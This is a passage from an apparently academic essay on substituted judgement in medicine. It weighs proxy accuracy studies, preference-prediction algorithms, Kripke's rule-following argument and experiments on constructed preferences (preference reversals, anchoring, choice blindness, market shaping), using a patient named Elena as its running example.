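Several philosophers would keep the standard's purpose but not require the proxy to choose as the patient would have. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, propose that a proxy should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued, including the influence she wanted to have on others. Predicting her choice is then only a rule of thumb, useful because people usually choose in line with their values. One of their examples is a man who loves his family but becomes angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignores their interests and always apologises later. If he were competent, he would ignore their interests again, but Phillips and Wendler see little point in repeating on his behalf a pattern he regretted.

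This is an improvement, because it relies on things Elena actually valued, which neither the surgeon's manner nor the quarrel about money affects. It also explains how some choices can be mistakes, since a patient can choose against the life she wants. But Phillips and Wendler accept that several options may fit that life equally well, and think it may relieve proxies to know that there is not always one correct decision. If treatment and refusal fit equally well with the life Elena valued, the proposal allows Marta to choose either.

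*A Mixed Judgment Standard* tries to supply the missing guidance by having the proxy ask what she would decide if the patient's values were her own. In its main example, Phil is a retired philosopher who lived for his family and for rational inquiry but became too anxious in old age to face even small decisions. He is now permanently unconscious on a respirator. He would probably have refused it before he became anxious, but afterward he could not have brought himself to. His daughter avoids choosing between the earlier and later Phil by taking on his values and weighing them herself, and she decides to stop the respirator.

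The method will usually produce an answer, but partly by adding something to the patient's values. Elena has another child besides Marta, and both children could understand her values perfectly and still weigh them differently. The answer would then depend on which of them had the legal authority. This weighing is construction in the terms used here, and the paper itself calls the resulting decision at best "jointly autonomous".

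Even if there is a definite answer about what a person would have chosen, it might not carry much authority. Broström and Johansson (2007) argue in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* that the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices seem not to apply to imagined choices. For example, choosing for oneself often feels good and teaches children to become independent, but a permanently unconscious patient gets neither benefit. Daniel Brudney, whose work Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) discuss in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, compares a lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness with a recent, lukewarm convert who has already belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. Brudney thinks the refusal should all but settle the first man's treatment but may count for rather little in the second man's, because it expresses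 much less of who he is.

Broström suggests that when a close relative asks what the patient would have chosen, she does so out of respect, much as she would go on listening to someone who could no longer speak. On this view, a wrong answer does no harm in itself if she honestly tried to get it right. This would give Marta a reason to keep asking what Elena would have chosen even if there were nothing to find, but it would not help her choose between two answers she had reached with equal respect.

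### What the accuracy studies measured

Shalowitz and colleagues describe 16 studies that compared patients' answers about imagined illnesses with their proxies' predictions of those answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, and her heart stops. The studies collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of people across 151 scenarios. The proxies predicted correctly 68% of the time.

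Proxies chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin at predicting patients' choices, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with greater accuracy. The median accuracy in that review was 71%.

Such percentages can make proxies look better than they are. In a stroke study that shares its main title with the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 proxies predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a proxy who knew nothing and always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement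 and 0 for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

Only five patients refused the drug, and the proxies predicted one of those refusals. The proxies did no better than chance at predicting whether patients would join a certain kind of clinical trial (kappa = −0.02).

Most proxies expect to do better than this. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over, in which more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% answered correctly. People who felt they knew were still right more often than those who did not.

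Broström and Johansson nevertheless deny that studies of this kind show proxies making inaccurate substituted judgements. Broström summarises their argument in four steps:

1. The standard concerns a choice that the patient never makes, so nobody can observe it and compare it with the prediction.
2. The standard does not specify the circumstances of that choice, and once somebody completes it, they may differ greatly from those of a research interview.
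3. They *should* differ. The patient should know the facts, have thought the matter through and be free of undue influence.
4. Proxies may be better at identifying that more considered choice than at predicting what someone tells an interviewer.

They suspect that the studies are based on a confusion between a preference about a hypothetical situation, which a healthy person can report today, and a hypothetical preference, which she would have if things were different.

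A little arithmetic shows that the fourth step is possible. Suppose a patient's reply in the interview matches her considered view 80% of the time. Suppose also that her proxy predicts the considered view correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the reply and the prediction agree if both match the considered view or if neither does:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

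The studies would then report 68% accuracy, even though proxies predicted the considered view correctly 80% of the time. They would also report 68% if every patient gave her considered view and proxies predicted it 68% of the time. The 80% figures are invented, but the reported percentage alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

The argument is therefore sound as far as it goes, but anyone who uses it to defend proxies must also accept that an interview cannot show that proxies are right. In Elena's case, all four steps also assume a considered view about losing ten years of memory, and it is in doubt whether such a view exists.

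### Predicting the choice by algorithm

Because relatives predict patients' choices so poorly, several researchers have proposed using computers instead. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule, based on American opinion surveys, that ignores the individual patient's views. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with proxies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%.

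According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made a fuller proposal in 2014. They wanted to use large surveys of people's backgrounds, attitudes and treatment preferences to build a statistical model that could estimate what a similar patient would want. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first such model to use machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They tested three versions of the model. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted more accurately than the people's partners. In Meier and colleagues' study of couples, which used the same Swiss survey programme, 63% wanted resuscitation, so always predicting yes would have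 been right about 63% of the time for that group.

A common objection is that statistics about other people do not reflect the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues hope that their proposed model, trained on the patient's own writings, will answer this objection. They cite a study in which models built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. But if a person's answer changes in those two weeks, a model that predicts the first answer is wrong about the second, and it is not obvious which answer reflects her values.

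The people who build these systems have to decide what to predict. *Up close and personal* (Biller-Andorno et al., 2021), which describes an effort to design a system for resuscitation decisions, identifies at least five options. The system could predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction she would have wanted, the one she and her doctor would have agreed on, whether the staff would in fact try to resuscitate her, or which decision would be best for her given the likely outcomes. A system that predicts one of these very well could still predict the others poorly.

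To check such predictions, Earp and colleagues suggest interviewing healthy people and studying patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Researchers would compare the predictions with what these patients say shortly before losing that ability and, if they recover, afterwards. Earp and colleagues grant that none of this removes the underlying problem, but argue that proxies face it too, so we should compare the available methods and use the best. This is persuasive for ordinary choices, because many people have had a view about resuscitation for years, and a survey can record it.

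When a person's values don't cover a case, a survey fills in the circumstances in which she would have been asked about it. Suppose researchers asked ten thousand healthy people whether they would give up ten years of memory to stay alive, and 70% of the women most like Elena said yes. The researchers would have had to choose how to describe the treatment. A model trained on the replies might predict very accurately what Elena would have told the same interviewer. Marta would still need a reason to rely on that answer rather than the one Elena would have given after a good week or after a bad week.

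Shalowitz and colleagues' rule has a similar limit. Its natural reading predicts that Elena would accept, because she would wake able to reason, communicate and form new memories. The rule fits the cases in the surveys behind it, but those were about people who would never remember anything again. To apply it to Elena, somebody has to decide that losing a decade is not that kind of loss.

### Plus and quus

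The philosopher Saul Kripke found a much more general version of this difficulty in Wittgenstein's later work, and set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, *quus*:

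x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both operations. The sceptic lets you search your whole past, including everything that has passed through your mind, and challenges you to find the fact that made you mean plus. You may have given yourself instructions, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, but you have only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A better memory would not help, because the question is whether there was any fact about what you meant.

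An obvious answer is that you meant plus because you *would have* said 125 if someone had asked. This applies the counterfactual proposal about Elena to arithmetic. Kripke has two main objections. The first is that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you would give no answer, but plus still has a value for them. The second is that you are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, the proposal implies that she means a different operation and always performs it correctly. To set her mistakes aside, we must already know which operation she meant. An observer of Elena's behaviour had a similar difficulty separating her preferences from her errors.

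The second objection applies to the idea that Elena wants whatever she would choose. If her refusal after a bad week *is* what she wants in that scene, it cannot be a mistake, even if she would have regretted it by the morning. If we count only the choices she would make in good conditions, we again have to say which conditions are good without already assuming what she wants.

Elena's values raise the same problem as "plus". She prized her independence, and whenever she used the word, she was both running her own life and aware of her own past. Everything she said and did therefore fits two ideas of independence. On the first, a person is independent if she manages her own affairs. On the second, she must also know who she has been for the last ten years without needing anyone to tell her. The treatment would preserve the first kind and destroy the second, and her keeping her own flat does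 not show which one she valued.

One reply to Kripke is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answered that simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact. Lewis gave a stronger version of the reply. He argued that some properties and operations are more *natural* than others, and that being natural is part of what makes something the meaning of a word, whether or not anyone has checked. This works well for addition, because quus has an arbitrary break at 57, but less well for Elena, because neither idea of independence has such a break and thoughtful people hold both.

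Paul Boghossian and others reply that meaning addition by "plus" is a real state of mind that can't be explained by dispositions or anything else more basic. If so, valuing independence might also be such a state, and might already extend to cases of lost memory. But this defends only the possibility that there is a fact about what Elena valued in those cases, and gives no reason to think that her state of mind did extend to them.

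Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual in his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein. We say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her if she says 5. We would also correct anyone who denied that Marta's mother wanted a sober surgeon, which is why Marta can confidently say that she did. We have no such agreement about the treatment. Marta and Daniel could disagree about what independence requires after memory loss without either seeming to have misunderstood the word.

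Kripke's argument, like the argument from behaviour alone, doesn't show that the treatment is a special case, because it counts equally against Elena's preference for a sober surgeon. If one of the replies to Kripke succeeds, familiar values do extend to many new cases, though perhaps not to the treatment. His argument does refute the simpler idea that Elena's past use of "independence" must already contain an answer that Marta could find by studying it closely enough.

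Wright's account of intention, if it also applies to values, suggests another reply. If Elena had woken and judged that one of the two kinds of independence was what she had cared about all along, her judgement would normally have settled the matter. Marta can imagine Elena reaching that judgement about either kind.

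## Experiments in which the way of asking changes the answer

If the doctors could wake Marta's mother, Elena, for an hour, they could ask her about the treatment in at least two ways. They could ask her to choose between accepting and refusing it, or they could ask for the most years of memory she would give up to stay alive. If she said seven, that would imply she would refuse a treatment that erases ten. Someone who already has a ranking of the options should reach the same verdict either way.

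This principle is called *procedure invariance*. Write x ≻ₘ y for "she ranks x above y when the doctors use method m". For any two methods m and n that are equivalent ways of asking,

x ≻ₘ y if and only if x ≻ₙ y.

Slovic points out that two objects come out in the same order whether a pan balance compares them directly or a sliding scale weighs them one at a time. The order of people's preferences, however, often changes with the way they are asked. These changes are his main evidence that people construct many preferences while they answer. He cites a proposal that people who design surveys about the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

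But a failure of invariance could have other causes. The person may have no preference, in which case her answer reveals nothing about what she wants and should vary haphazardly when someone repeats the question. She may have a preference that one of the questions measures badly. That question should then push her answers in a consistent direction, and a better question should correct them. Or she may form a preference on the spot from things she cares about, with the question influencing which of them come to mind. Her answers should then also shift predictably, but there need not be a correct question.

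### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The *safe bet* has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The *long shot* has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, which had no money at stake, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

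The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced it higher 94% of the time. So a student's choice revealed very little about which bet he would price higher. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. Those ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when they matched, so it is unlikely that the students were indifferent between the bets.

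In another experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they made their final ones. They still reversed 56% of their safe-bet choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic then found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets there, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

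Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them.

Economists had good reason to doubt these results, which threatened their theory of choice. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the possibility that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. They ran the sessions themselves, paid real money and let participants say that they were indifferent. Participants reversed 56% of their safe-bet choices with nothing at stake and 70% when they could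 win money.

Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants, but the reversals persisted. The effect has replicated better than most in this literature, although Slovic reports that some market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated it.

A reversal could mean that someone's preferences are circular. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If each bet is worth exactly its price to her, then she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, which is worth $6 to her, and prefers $6 to $4, which is what the safe bet is worth to her. The alternative is that she values a bet differently when she prices it than when she chooses. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished the two explanations by adding a sum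 of money between the two prices, such as $5, as another option. If the long shot is worth $6 to her, she should choose it over $5, so taking the $5 would show that she had overpriced it.

Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, meaning that people ranked the bets differently depending on how they were asked. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals, so people seem to have had a real preference that their prices measured badly. In a related study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a dinner for two, as one would expect if people give money prizes extra weight when they have to answer in money.

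Slovic warns, though, that an inflated price does not show that the choice reveals a true preference. The students had probably never considered a 33% chance of winning $16, so it is hard to believe that they already had a ranking of the bets. Their answers were too orderly to be random. Most plausibly, they formed both the choice and the price on the spot, and gave one feature of the bets too much weight when setting the price.

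### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then gave the most she would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet almost everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

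They called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, because the level of the prices was arbitrary but the differences between them made sense. They found it again when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who first considered an offer of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who first considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer.

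Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, describe a similar experiment with gambles, in which students denied that the digits had affected their prices. Weber and Johnson's explanation is that considering a number makes it easier to recall information that fits it. They think people form preferences from memory, rather than inventing them afresh each time or keeping them in a fixed form.

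Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects for consumer goods and gambles, and a 2014 repetition of the noise experiment also found a smaller effect than the original. An arbitrary number probably affects the prices people give somewhat, but a threefold difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

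If the effect is real, a person can have some preferences beforehand and form others on the spot. The students seem to have known that they liked the keyboard more than the trackball, but not how many dollars the keyboard was worth to them. Elena could also be sure that losing nine years is better than losing ten without having a limit in mind. If a doctor first asked whether she would accept losing two years, she might settle on a lower limit than if he had started with thirty. Her later answers could then all be consistent with that limit, but this would not show that she had it before he asked.

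### Defending an answer one never gave

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap a person's answer and see whether she notices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first did this with photographs of faces. Each participant chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give her the other photograph and asked why she had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

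Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg adapted the trick to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They had 160 people rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, some about general principles and others about issues in the news. A patch of glue on the back of the clipboard then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. When the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, 69% missed at least one of the changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

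The same group altered voters' answers on policy questions before a Swedish election. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and up to 48% of the voters were then willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions.

Wu extended the method to ratings of AI replies. Fifty people compared pairs of replies and explained their choices, but on a fifth of the trials the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, they praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", though it said that Lucifer was a planet.

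Choice blindness has appeared with faces, moral opinions, political opinions and AI replies, but people who show it may still have had a real preference when they chose, then forgotten it or trusted the form in front of them. Wu's participants could not see the two replies side by side when they explained their choice. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they did not report the swap, so part of their first judgement had survived.

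The experiments are better evidence about what happens after a person has answered. Someone can sincerely defend a view that she did not hold before the experimenter attributed it to her, and she may then keep it. Wu cites studies in which swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices. At least the preference for the swapped answer was formed during the experiment. If Elena woke and gave eloquent reasons for refusing, she would show that she could make sense of refusing, but she might have been able to do the same for accepting.

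### Preferences that shift during a decision

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured people's preferences before, during and after a decision. They asked 28 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing and to rate features such as a private office or a long commute from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two offers. One had a short commute and a private office but low pay and little holiday, while the other had better pay and more holiday but a long commute and a cubicle. The students rated the features again while deciding and once more a week later.

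By the time participants chose a job, they rated its good features as better and its drawbacks as less serious than they had at the start, and they rated the rejected job as worse. A week later, as far as the researchers could tell, the ratings had returned to their starting levels.

A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, measured how quickly this happened. For the second pair, the average lean towards the chosen job rose from 0.84 points before the choice to 1.56 at the time of choosing, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. When the students were grouped by the job they had chosen, ratings in three of the four groups returned to their starting level within 10 to 15 minutes. The exception was the group that had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair, whose lean was 0.31 points at the start and still 1.19 in the last test.

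Several earlier studies by the same researchers also found the shift, but the evidence that it fades comes from two experiments in which students at one university considered hypothetical jobs. The questions also differed slightly, because only those asked at the time of decision named the company. The name may have reminded students of the job's salary and made its cubicle seem more bearable.

Simon and colleagues stress that the students' choices fitted their initial preferences, and that deciding amplified those preferences and did not reverse them. So the students had real preferences, and the extra strength was constructed to make a close choice easier. A doctor who asked Elena how she felt just after she had decided might record far more conviction than she had an hour earlier or would have an hour later. But the effect could last longer for Elena, who had never thought about losing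 a decade. Simon and colleagues expect more lasting effects when the features of a choice are new to someone, as they are for a first-time parent buying a pushchair.

### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, many people's answers changed almost at random from one interview to the next. In 1964 he concluded that these people had no opinion but had answered anyway, and he called such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that later researchers found people's answers change greatly when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

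Researchers have often found such instability, but they disagree about its cause. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of it came from vague questions, and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. A simple example shows why it is hard to tell. Suppose 75% of people answer a yes-or-no question the same way twice. Perhaps half of them have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin:

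0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Or perhaps everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it 15% of the time:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

The first group includes many people with no preference, while the second consists entirely of people whose preferences the survey measures badly.

People can have preferences that they describe badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only their past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, and an agent given only their instructions predicted 71%. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the past choices. So people apparently had preferences to describe, but struggled to put them into words.

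Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two sets of human feedback on AI. In the first, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical reply to an identical message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, and a reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

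These classifications depend on the researchers' own judgement, and someone who rates "Hello" at 10 may just have been careless. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases don't show how common any of these problems are.

The second set is from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI would be. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

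The finding that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests comes from this second set alone. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report in their appendix that 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts are easy to change.

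The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. A rater counted as inconsistent if her scores varied widely among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm. She would therefore look inconsistent if she judged a worried question differently from a request for instructions, but consistent if she condemned every request on the theme. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters affects the results, but not that the excluded raters lacked preferences. The reactor example is better evidence of a judgement formed on the spot, or of careless reading.

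### From gambles to moral dilemmas

Nobody will ask Marta to put a price on her mother's memories, so distortions that arise only with money matter little to her. The difference between choosing and trading off matters more, because it also appears when lives are at stake. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. The researchers inferred that anyone who valued the more expensive programme at less than its actual cost of $55 million would choose the cheaper one. On that basis, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

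According to the researchers, people who have to choose tend to go by whatever matters most, which is also easier to justify, while people who fill in a number have to weigh one thing against another. The doctors' two questions to Elena differ in the same way. If she had to choose, she might put staying alive first and accept the treatment. But to name the most years she would give up, she would have to weigh her life against her marriage, and she might set the limit at seven.

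Moral opinions seem somewhat harder to shift than judgements about faces. People notice 13% of the swaps when judging faces but, according to Wu, between a third and a half when the answers are about morality. The experiments also make it easy for small influences to change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair nearly equal average value, and Simon and colleagues made the two jobs similarly attractive. Participants usually had only minutes to answer and little to lose. A change of wording is unlikely to reverse a strong preference, such as Elena's for a sober surgeon over a drunk one.

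But her choice about the treatment resembles the experiments in the most important ways. It is unfamiliar, and her values give her strong reasons on both sides. Its importance might make her think harder, but that would not give her a ranking she had never formed. Even professional philosophers can judge moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. If the doctors asked Elena both questions and she accepted the treatment but set her limit at seven years, they could show her the conflict and let her resolve it. She might then recognise one answer as a mistake, or settle on a ranking she did not have when she woke.

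## Whether stable preferences lie beneath unstable choices

A patient who gives two conflicting answers and then settles on one may have found out what she wanted all along. The economist Charles Plott thought people often learn their preferences this way. He and David Grether had earlier tried to discredit preference reversals but ended up confirming them. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that each person has stable, consistent preferences, but that her first choices in an unfamiliar task may not reflect them. People "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, 2008). On this view, their errors should fade with good incentives, practice and feedback.

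If Plott is right, the experiments on wording and pricing show only that people answer badly at first. Marta's mother, Elena, could then have a latent preference about the treatment even if an hour of questioning would not reveal it.

### What discovery predicts

If people's answers grew more stable, that would not prove Plott right, because a person can also make up her mind on the spot and then stick to her answer. His hypothesis and construction differ in where they predict answers will settle. Suppose experimenters divide people into groups at random, and each group learns separately how much it values something. If the valuations existed beforehand, the groups' averages should end up about as close together as they started. If people build their valuations from whatever they come across, each group may settle at a different level.

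The hypothesis also makes experiments harder to interpret. If people need practice to discover their preferences, their first answers are weak evidence of what they prefer, but practice on many different tasks may let one task influence another. *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 2001) therefore recommends giving each participant just one distinct choice with real consequences. It reviews tests that had used this design and finds the same violations of the standard theory of risky choice as in other experiments.

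The best-known violation of this kind is the Allais paradox, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. People first choose between a certain $500,000 (A) and a gamble that will probably pay the same but might pay $2.5 million or nothing (B). They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 (C) and a 10% chance of $2.5 million (D). Many choose A and D. A draw from 100 numbered tickets shows why this is inconsistent:

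| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2.5m | $500,000 | $2.5m |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Leonard Savage chose A and D when he first saw the problem, although choosing both violates his own theory. He then worked through the tickets and switched from D to C.

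Plott could call this a discovery, but Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers. He could also have become just as consistent by switching from A to B, since the theory didn't specify which of his choices he had to give up.

### Practice in markets

In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) tested whether practice removes such anomalies. Each of 175 students bought and sold two bets in six-round auctions where the middle offer set the price. One bet had an 81% chance of paying £4, and the other had a 19% chance of paying £18. After the auctions, the students chose between the two bets.

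Sellers at first asked for considerably more than buyers offered for the same bet, but by the sixth round the difference in market prices was no longer statistically significant. Preference reversals, however, persisted. In the selling-price data, 49 students made the usual reversal in the first round, choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher, and 42 did so in the last. Reversals in the opposite direction rose from 10 to 19, so the total hardly changed. In the buying-price data, the usual reversals rose from 39 to 41 and the opposite ones from 10 to 12.

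An auction corrects only the errors that cost someone money. Suppose the long shot is worth £4 to a woman who asks £6 for it. If the market price is £5, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1, which gives her a reason to ask for less. If the price is £3, she would have kept the bet anyway, so she learns nothing. Choosing between the two bets provides even less feedback, since Loomes and colleagues only recorded which one each student preferred.

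Stronger penalties do make people more consistent. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, people whose prices contradicted their choices had to make a circle of trades that lost them money, and they quickly stopped contradicting themselves. Loomes and colleagues object that people rarely face such direct penalties for inconsistency in ordinary life, except in confidence tricks.

The best evidence for Plott concerns probabilities. People tend to treat a small chance as if it were larger than it is. If w(p) is the weight someone gives to a probability p, the standard theory requires

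w(p) = p,

which is a straight line on a graph. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* (2009) reports an experiment in which 62 people made repeated choices between gambles. The weights moved significantly towards the line when people saw the result of each gamble straight after choosing it, but not when they chose without seeing results. This is what Plott predicted. Still, they may have learned how often a 10% chance comes off, which is a fact about gambles and not about what they want.

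### Prices that form the valuations they seem to reveal

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) set out a rival explanation for the effects of practice in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*. On their *shaping hypothesis*, people adjust their valuations towards the prices they see, even when the prices tell them nothing useful. In a simple version, a person's next bid is

next bid = last bid + θ × (last price − last bid),

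where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If θ is ¼, someone who asked £1 and saw a price of 60p would next ask 90p. Her bids would become steadier, just as they would if she were discovering her preference.

Tufano separated the two explanations with a drink made of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. The drink had no outside price for people to copy, and how much one person disliked it was no guide to how much another would. Two hundred people each tasted 30 ml and then stated, over six rounds, how much money they would need to drink another 60 ml. They traded in randomly assigned groups of five or seven, and the middle bid set each group's price.

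In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. Bids had converged within each group, but the amount varied between groups, which is what shaping predicts but discovery does not. All the participants had tasted the drink, so they did not lack experience with it.

The experimenters also ranked everyone's bids on a blackboard, so people may have been following their neighbours and not just the price. By contrast, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* (Tufano, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found no significant movement towards prices. It also tested whether mentioning arbitrary amounts between 5p and £1.25 would influence the first bids, and found no significant effect.

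A market can shape valuations and correct errors at the same time. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) separated these effects by exposing some of its 204 participants to prices so good or so bad that misstating a valuation cost them nothing. Irrelevant prices then strongly affected valuations. When errors became costly again, this influence sometimes weakened but did not disappear. Isoni and colleagues still consider it "too extreme" to call preferences completely malleable, and think that people have some kind of underlying preferences that outside influences can alter.

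The vinegar experiment fits that view. Presumably hardly anyone in any group wanted to drink the mixture for nothing, but the group they were in affected how much money would make up for the taste. If a doctor told Elena what most patients in her position had chosen, it probably wouldn't change her love for Daniel, but it might change how much of her life with him she would give up to survive.

### Settled habits and untried tastes

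Even if everyone has true preferences, settled behaviour may not reveal them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tested this in *Preference Discovery* by giving 646 people fixed but hidden values for imaginary fruits. Participants spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds and earned money according to the values of what they chose. They could always buy "bread", worth a known 65 points. They saw a rough guess of each fruit's value, which the program replaced with the true value once they bought one.

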